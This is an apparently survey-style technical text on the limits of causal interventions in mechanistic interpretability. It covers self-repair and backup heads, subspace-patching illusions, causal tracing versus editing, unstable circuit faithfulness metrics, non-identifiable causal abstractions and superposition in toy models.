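Most claims about circuits in language models are based on removing or replacing a component and inferring whether the model was using it from whether the output changes. But the output can change even if the model wasn't using the component, and it can stay the same even if the component matters.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while studying the Name Movers, the three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the end of a sentence about two people. To check whether other heads did the same job, they removed all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the model without these heads and found new heads with a direct effect on the logits. They called the eight strongest the Backup Name Movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resemble Name Movers,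 two attend equally to both names and copy them, and two copy the repeated name.

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to compensate for the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

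"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit moves when researchers replace the layer's output and recompute everything after it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

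In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later components' response explained 92% of the variance.

Much of the later layers' response to an ablation is weaker suppression rather than replacement of what was removed. Late MLP blocks tend to lower the logit of the model's top token, and they lower it less when an attention layer that supports that token is missing. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged can therefore mean either that the model doesn't use the component's information or that it does and a backup supplied it. Suppose a component writes x. In one network, a later component cancels any x it receives, so x never reaches the output. In another, a later component supplies x only when it is missing. Removing the first component's x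 leaves both outputs unchanged, but only the second network's answer depends on what x represents.

Layers also cancel each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between what adjacent layers add to the residual stream, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. Over about 100,000 tokens, it averaged roughly −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. GPT-2 and Phi lack the pattern, so GPT-2 small, the usual test case for circuits, may be a poor guide to how much of a layer's output survives in other models.

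Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that previous-token and induction heads don't show it, perhaps because the model relies on these heads to do their basic jobs on every prompt.

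A circuit search can still find the most important components despite partial repair, because a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they rank highest even when their effects are underestimated by a third. The search makes errors on borderline components, and on behaviours where repair is nearly complete, such as the name task.

### Testing components together

Ablating one component at a time can miss components that matter. Suppose a mechanism has two components, A and B, and the model's logit difference is 4 when the mechanism works and 0 when it fails. In an OR gate, either component is enough, so ablating only one leaves the difference at 4. In an AND gate, the model needs both, so ablating either one reduces it to 0.

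| Components left in place | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| Only A | 4 | 0 |
| Only B | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

As with noising in general, removing A or B alone has no effect in the OR gate, although removing both lowers performance by 4. In the AND gate, removing either one lowers performance by 4, so the separate effects add up to 8, twice the largest possible drop. To tell the gates apart, a researcher can remove B first and then measure the effect of removing A again. That effect rises from 0 to 4 in the OR gate and falls from 4 to 0 in the AND gate.

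*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns this into a search method. It removes a set of main components, which the researcher must already know, and ranks the others by how much their effects grow. The method recovered the documented backups in GPT-2 small, and the paper also evaluates it on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the ordinary patching score for one component already mixes its own effect with interactions of this kind. In the name-copying circuit, this makes some components look unimportant and others look more important than they are.

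Philosophers know a version of this problem. Mueller and colleagues trace causal interpretability back to David Lewis's account of causation, in which an event depends on a cause only if the event would not have happened without the cause. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by Lewis's test Suzy's throw made no difference. The usual answer is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, in which case the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw.

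Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, apply the same idea to Transformers. While they patch a set of components, they pin some of the later ones to the values from the original run, so that these can't compensate. They tried this on the two groups of heads that copy names in GPT-2 small:

| Group patched | Ordinary score | Score with pinning, averaged over many choices |
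|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The ordinary score ranks the backups above the heads they back up, and pinning reverses the order. But if both parts of an OR gate are already fully active, pinning can't reveal the effect of removing one part, because the other still supplies the answer. The researcher still has to remove both together.

A large model has too many sets of heads to test them all, so the search program in *Slaying the Hydra* draws sets at random, makes the members of high-scoring sets more likely to be drawn again, and gradually shrinks the sets. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it beat the gradient-based estimates on average. With a single setting per model, it barely beat exact patching of one head at a time, averaging 0.65 against 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that removing the circuit destroys the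 behaviour as thoroughly as patching every head. Pinning every eligible head lowered the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. The practical gain on Llama was speed, since the search took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

Self-repair is therefore mostly a measurement problem. The backup components are part of the mechanism, and intervening on several components at once can reveal them, although the resulting circuit is larger than the one found with single ablations.

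### Activations that no prompt produces

An intervention can also create a combination of activations that no text would produce. Training didn't include such combinations, so the model's response may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

Normalisation gives a simple example. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that grows with the length of the vector. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head whose output goes straight to the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

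change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

In an invented example, the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit gains 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and loses 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, for a net change of −0.21. The head appears to have less than half its real effect, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

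The choice of replacement matters here. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the rescaling enlarged the remaining logits 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. Zeroing another head's output could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding S fixed, or patching individual paths instead of whole components. These steps keep the model closer to its usual states but don't guarantee that it stays in them.

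### The subspace illusion

Researchers often want to patch one feature and leave the rest of a component alone. They choose a unit vector v and replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched h = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Here h_A comes from the run that supplies the new value, and h_B from the run that receives it. Researchers usually find v by optimising for a direction whose patch changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have the intended effect even when the model does not use that direction.

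A network with three hidden units illustrates how patching can mislead. For an input x, its hidden units are h = (x, 0, x) and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Unit 1 tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero, so the output depends on the input only through unit 3. Suppose we patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations in the two runs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and replacing the second's component along v with the first's gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the network's normal output for x = 5.

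By the usual standard this is a perfect result, yet unit 3 has not changed. The patch read the difference between the inputs from a unit with no influence on the output and wrote it into a unit that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in an MLP block of GPT-2 small on the name task, where replacing the block's entire activation had little effect. In the small network, removing unit 1 from v exposes the problem. This leaves (0, 1, 0), and ordinary activations do not differ along that direction, so the patch does nothing. For real components, Makelov and colleagues proposed a related check: remove the whole part of v that later weights map to zero, then patch again.

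Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. A network may spread a real feature over several directions, including some that the next weights ignore, so an explanation that everyone would accept can fail the check. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply makes the check less conclusive, but the arithmetic above is still correct, and a successful patch along an optimised direction is not enough evidence that the model uses that direction. The direction should also work on prompts not used to find it, and it should fit the results of other experiments on the component.

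### Locating a fact and editing it

Even an accurate intervention may measure something other than what a researcher wants to know. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of denoising, to try to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the clean residual stream at one position and one layer at a time.

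On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Further tests pointed to the MLP blocks in the middle layers at that position. The team then used a method called ROME to write new facts into the weights of one such block. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

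*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact, and found almost no relation between the size of the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should succeed most in the layers with the largest tracing effects, but they often worked in layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer alone predicted editing success quite well, and adding the tracing result explained at most a few per cent more of the variance, even for versions of the editing task designed to resemble tracing.

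Both sets of results can be right. Causal tracing identifies places where restoring clean information is enough to bring back an answer. An edit adds something new to the residual stream, and because later layers read everything that earlier ones have written, edits at many different places can override the old answer. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues make a similar point about circuits: the set of components that supports a behaviour need not be the set whose removal disables it. Causal tracing therefore does not reveal where to change the model. To find out, researchers have to make the edit and test it on reworded versions of the fact and on neighbouring facts that should stay the same.

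### Scores that depend on the test

A faithfulness score depends on the test as well as the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, shows how much the details of the ablation affect the score, and concludes that the ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. For example, if the replacement values still indicate that a name has been repeated, the circuit doesn't have to detect the repetition itself.

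How results are summarised can also reverse a comparison. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues plot faithfulness against circuit size for two rankings of heads on subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. The first ranking recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward, while the second recovers nothing until the circuit includes about 1% of the heads, and then overshoots the full model. The second ranking has the larger area under the curve, 1.01 to 0.94. But the first scores higher, 0.76 to 0.59, on a metric that gives more weight to small circuits and no credit for overshooting. Both summaries are valid, so it makes sense to report several, along with the exact ablation.

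A harder problem is that different search methods may disagree about which components belong to the circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two methods on six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. EAP-IG, an attribution method, averages gradients between the corrupted and clean runs. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did, since the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

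### Circuits that serve every task

That second number suggests that a circuit can pass the usual tests without being about its task. Li and Subramani checked this with 1,000 examples per task. For each example they took the top 10% of components by attribution score, and they defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half of the examples. They then asked how much of each example's circuit the task's circuit covered (consistency), and how much more accuracy a task lost without its own circuit than without another task's (specificity). The results with EAP-IG depended on the unit of analysis:

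| Unit | Median share covered | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits made of whole components were stable and, for most tasks, causally important. But removing the addition circuit harmed performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. These shared components seem to do general processing that the model needs for almost any task.

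Disabling the components unique to one task's circuit tended to reduce performance on other tasks as much as on that task. Addition was the exception, since its unique components accounted for 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Whole components have low specificity partly because they are coarse units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks can use different neurons in the same block. The figure for neurons is more troubling because, if few of the same neurons recur from one addition problem to the next, no short list of neurons describes how the model adds. However, noisy attribution scores could also make the neurons identified for each problem differ. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers may need to treat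 a circuit as varying with the input.

### One task, several mechanisms

Circuit searches average their scores over a dataset and return a single subgraph, so they can't reveal that the model handled some examples differently. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) demonstrates this by mixing addition with an unrelated task, entity binding, in which the prompt states which object is in which box and the model must name what one of the boxes holds. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity binding circuit and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the faithfulness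 scores could mistake this combination of two circuits for a single mechanism.

The same may happen within a task. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote variants of four tasks that kept the rule but changed the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. Using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. The table counts pairs of variants by whether the circuits carried over.

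| Task | In both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. In GPT-2 small, circuits did not transfer in both directions for any of the seven pairs of name-task variants. An automatic search found those circuits, so the result does not directly test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found by hand, but it suggests that their account is specific to the sentence pattern they studied.

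These counts probably overstate the diversity. Any shortfall larger than the sampling noise counted as a failure, and a circuit for a hard variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. Even the pairs that failed in both directions shared many connections, with a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs that transferred fully.

Some behaviours that people describe with one phrase may not have a single small circuit. Continuing a repeated sequence behaves like a task with one compact circuit, but for "say what is in the box", the evidence points to several overlapping mechanisms. A better ablation might remove the effects of self-repair or normalisation, but it would not solve this problem.

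Before searching for circuits, Rai, Geva and Yao record which connections matter for each example and group examples with similar patterns. They then look for a circuit in each group. The circuits for different groups had distinct patterns of faithfulness, and the method did not need labels for which variant each example came from. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since two examples can have different attribution scores even when the model processes them with the same algorithm.

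## Whether causal tests can single out one explanation

To explain how a model does a task, a researcher has to propose an algorithm and say where in the model each intermediate result can be found. The researcher can test both together by changing an intermediate result inside the model and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. It is harder to determine whether only one algorithm can pass this test.

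### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b in one group of neurons. The researcher runs the network on a base input, 2, 3 and 4, and on a source input, 6, 1 and 5. The correct answers are 9 and 12. The researcher then runs the base input again, but replaces the activations of those neurons with their activations from the source run, where a + b was 7. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 7 + 4 = 11.

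That number is the right answer to neither input, which makes the test demanding. Other hypotheses about the same neurons imply other outputs:

| What the swapped neurons hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 11 |
| Only a | 13 |
| Only b | 7 |
| Only c | 10 |
| The final answer | 12 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches activations in the ordinary way but compares the result with the output of an algorithm that has undergone the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the two outputs agree. A task that takes three single-digit numbers has 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a random sample.

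Causal abstraction is the formal relation behind the test. It holds when interventions on a simple algorithm and on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition roughly as

τ(network under intervention i) = algorithm under intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In the example, τ translates the group's activations into the number 7, and ω translates overwriting those neurons into setting a + b to 7. The equation has to hold for every intervention in an agreed set.

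*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement of this kind does not by itself show where in the network the variables are. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, requires a separate, non-overlapping set of neurons for each variable. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand that meets this requirement. One neuron outputs x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both output zero exactly when the two inputs are equal, so the pair represents the variable "x₁ equals x₂".

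### Learning what to swap

In trained networks, variables rarely correspond to separate sets of neurons. Geiger and other colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They could not find sets of neurons that stood for "the first two match" and "the last two match", but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations.

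Distributed alignment search, the method they used, learns the rotation. The researcher proposes an algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates, k, the variable may occupy. Then:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by a rotation matrix R.
2. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to make the algorithm's answer more probable.

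The network's own weights stay fixed during training. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on held-out pairs. With k = 1, the procedure patches along a single learned direction, which is the setting of the subspace illusion.

In 2023 Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to look for the variables of an arithmetic task. Gradient descent makes such a search feasible in a model of that size because it avoids testing groups of neurons one by one. But the researchers still had to propose the algorithms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) note in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that Wu's team wrote a few candidates by hand and that no systematic method exists for choosing them. A good score for one candidate therefore doesn't show how an untried one would have scored.

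### Swaps that should change nothing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, applies the same idea to resampling ablation. The researcher replaces activations with their values on other inputs, chosen so that the hypothesis implies no change in behaviour. If the neurons hold only a + b, replacing their activations for 2 and 3 with those for 4 and 1 should leave the network's output at 9. Parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from unrelated inputs. If performance falls, the hypothesis is missing something that matters.

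This test is weak at rejecting hypotheses that are too detailed. If a researcher claims that the neurons hold a and b separately, the test only allows swaps between inputs with the same a and the same b. These swaps can hardly change the neurons, so the claim passes even if the network has already added the two numbers. An interchange intervention between inputs with different sums at least forces a change that the researcher must predict.

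### Many explanations of one small network

More than one algorithm can also pass each test. For example, a network might keep a, b and c separate until its last layer, where it adds all three. Swapping the neurons for a and b gives 11, as (a + b) + c requires. Swapping the neurons for b and c gives 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, as a + (b + c) requires. The network passes for both algorithms because the translation τ does the adding, although the network itself computes neither intermediate sum before the last layer.

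Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively on logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They analysed it in two ways that correspond to the field's main approaches.

The circuit-first analysis tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR without error. It then assigned a logic gate to each neuron wherever the gate's values were consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. The algorithm-first analysis took only two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate gates with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

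Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements of an algorithm rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

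The circuit-first totals exaggerate the disagreement. In one network that Méloux and colleagues list in detail, some interpretations differ only in whether a neuron is an OR gate or copies its first input. The two would give different outputs only if the first input were false and the second true, and the earlier neurons never produce that combination. A researcher could tell them apart by forcing the combination, but the consistency check involves no interventions. The algorithm-first results are harder to dismiss because they passed tests that used interventions. In the same network, 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR had a perfect match.

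It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still much simpler than a Transformer. A language model must use its neurons for far more tasks, which might rule out some alternative explanations, but it also has far more parts that could support one.

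### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation between network and algorithm can be any reversible function rather than a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
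- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for Transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Together, the assumptions allow a complicated enough translation to identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do with it, and then choose activations that lead to the required output.

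To test whether such a function could be found in practice as well as proved to exist, they trained some on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models' task was to choose between two names. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. With a reversible neural network as the translation, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation scored nearly 100% at every step they tested, including those before step 3,000.

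The experiments did not always match the theorem. On the task of comparing two pairs, an algorithm that copies the first object scored near 50% whichever translation was used. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a translation network that was too small. Still, an untrained model can get a high score, so a high score alone is not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

### Allowing only linear translations

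An obvious remedy is to allow only rotations again. In the Pythia experiment, the accuracy of linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only after full training, as it should in a test of a learned algorithm. But this restriction assumes that models store variables linearly, and a linear search will miss a real mechanism where that assumption fails. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents non-linearly, though small recurrent networks have learned some non-linear representations.

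Linear translations can also find mechanisms that don't exist. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output. In an invented example, g is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, while n is positive for a singular verb and negative for a plural one. The model chooses the verb from n alone. "The man" gives g = −1 and n = 1, and "the woman" gives g = 1 and n = 1.

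The same activations can also be described by the coordinates g − n and g, which is a reversible linear change. "The man" becomes (−2, −1) and "the woman" becomes (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from "the woman" to "the man" gives (0, −1). In the original coordinates, this is g = −1 and n = −1, so the model writes "are" after "the man". The swap suggests that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, but the model does not follow that rule.

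The researchers trained a search for this false rule on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. A rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates strongly changed the verb on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect, but the paper proves that they can also produce such features under stricter conditions.

A false match is more worrying when the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, so it might well have a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly richer translation found a two-dimensional subspace that seemed to contain it, and swaps there changed the tens digit as predicted. Yet removing the subspace only lowered addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. Self-repair could have hidden some of the damage, but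 the geometry also suggested a false match. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas for real subject-verb agreement the two could be aligned.

They could also use the carry signal to shift the answer by numbers other than ten. This suggests that a useful control for any alignment search is to look for a rule the model plainly does not follow, using the same kind of translation. If that search succeeds, success with the favoured hypothesis is little evidence that the model follows it.

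### New inputs and shorter explanations

Requiring an alignment to work on new inputs removes some false matches. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear translations on names absent from training, accuracy was low. The translations had apparently memorised facts about particular names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that questions about which translations to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction.

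However, some kinds of new test reveal more than others. The same non-linear translations did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, and the false rule about gender and verbs held on sentences outside its training set. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects will also separate new ones, so the false rule holds for them too. In the carry experiment, new kinds of intervention, such as removing the subspace, revealed more than further examples of the same swap would have.

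Another possibility is to prefer the simplest explanation that passes the causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a good philosophical reason to care about simplicity. They connect understanding with compression, since someone who has grasped a regularity can reproduce many observations from a short description. They add that compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

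Simplicity can justify choosing an explanation that fits slightly worse. Suppose a network checks whether two objects match and gets one pair wrong. An algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network's behavior perfectly. Geiger and colleagues observe that the matching algorithm without the exception may still explain more, because it lets a researcher say that the network misrepresented the pair and that this caused the error.

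Simplicity is less helpful as a rule for choosing among explanations that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. Both the algorithm and its translation into activations can be more or less simple, and a shorter algorithm may need a more complicated translation. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Those who trained classifiers on activations had the same argument about how complex a classifier should be, and did not settle it.

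### Accepting more than one explanation

Different explanations of a network can all be true if they describe the same process at different levels. Examples are "the network adds three numbers", "it adds the first two and then the third", and a list of its matrix multiplications. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by fixing both the behaviour and the level of description. Their alternatives are rival accounts of which gates the network computes, or where it computes them.

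Researchers can also accept rival explanations if their purpose is to predict and control the model. Two explanations that give the same predictions for every intervention anyone will make are equally useful for that purpose. If their predictions differ for some intervention, a researcher can perform it and perhaps discard one explanation. This seems a reasonable policy for fixing a particular fault, but it gives up the original claim of reverse engineering, that the description is the algorithm the model uses.

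Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that claim. They hold that a network contains its own explanation, in the form of the computations it has learned. They call an account explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, so reproducing the output is not enough. They also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable. This is the right standard for reverse engineering, but applying it requires deciding when a step "matches" an activation vector, which again means choosing a translation.

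A more modest question is whether two models work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates this without first interpreting either model, and tries it on toy and pretrained language models. This could save researchers work when they move from one model to another, though they would still need to interpret at least one of them.

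### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even for a single hypothesis, a score from a sample of swaps is only an estimate. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and every score lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval with a half-width of

√(ln 40 / 2n)

For 2,000 tests this is about 0.03. But researchers seldom work that way. They look at results as they come in, stop when the score seems good enough, and concentrate on interventions that have already caused failures. Each of these habits can make an ordinary interval misleading.

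*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. A simple version widens the half-width at 2,000 tests to about 0.07. In a better version, each possible value of the true average has an imaginary gambler who bets against it before every test. If the value is correct, its gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever growing the starting money twentyfold, so the method rules out any value whose gambler does. The values that remain form the interval, which shrinks quickly when scores vary little. For circuits in GPT-2 small, its half-width was about 0.005.

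The method also lets a researcher search for failures. It gives less weight to interventions the researcher chose more often than originally planned, so the average still applies to the original plan. Someone who tests many circuits and reports the best must require stronger evidence for each, for example by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of circuits.

The guarantee covers the average of one chosen score over a stated range of inputs and interventions, and changing that range can change the result. Asiaee compressed an image classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a layer, then swapped random subsets of the retained neurons between images. The compressed network agreed with the original 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A high average also doesn't rule out rare failures, since a score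 of 0.96 is compatible with complete failure on 4% of cases.

A certificate also can't select the true circuit. Asiaee tested five circuits for the task of choosing between two names, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned when their heads received clean activations:

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests needed to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 840 |
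| 7 | 0.959 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 357 |

All five circuits passed. The smallest contains only Name Movers, whose clean activations already include the effects of the earlier heads that this circuit leaves out. Asiaee describes the method as solving estimation but not identification, because more tests make the score more certain without showing that the proposed circuit captures the model's causal structure.

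## Learned features and attribution graphs

Before researchers can test an explanation, they have to choose the units it describes. Most of the circuits so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) objects that components this large play many unrelated roles in different texts, which fits Li and Subramani's finding that such circuits are rarely specific to one task. Single neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) adds that a neuron's activation is often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when it is really active. Many researchers have therefore turned to features that a second network learns from the model's activations, although others dispute that neurons are so hard to interpret.

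### Five features in two dimensions

The case for learned features rests on superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show superposition happening. Its input x is a list of n features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover them:

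h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network's best strategy is to store the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it still does this when features are active most of the time, but it starts to store more than m features as they become rarer.

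The simplest arrangement puts two features in one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h represents the first feature and a negative h the second. This works perfectly when only one feature is active, but when both equal 1, h is zero and the network detects neither.

When the researchers gave the network two dimensions for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the five directions formed a regular pentagon. For example, suppose the vectors have length 1.2 and the bias b is −0.45. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the dot products are about 1.45 for feature 1, 0.45 for its two neighbours and −1.17 for the other two. Adding the bias reduces the first to about 1 and the neighbours to about 0, and the ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the network recovers the input.

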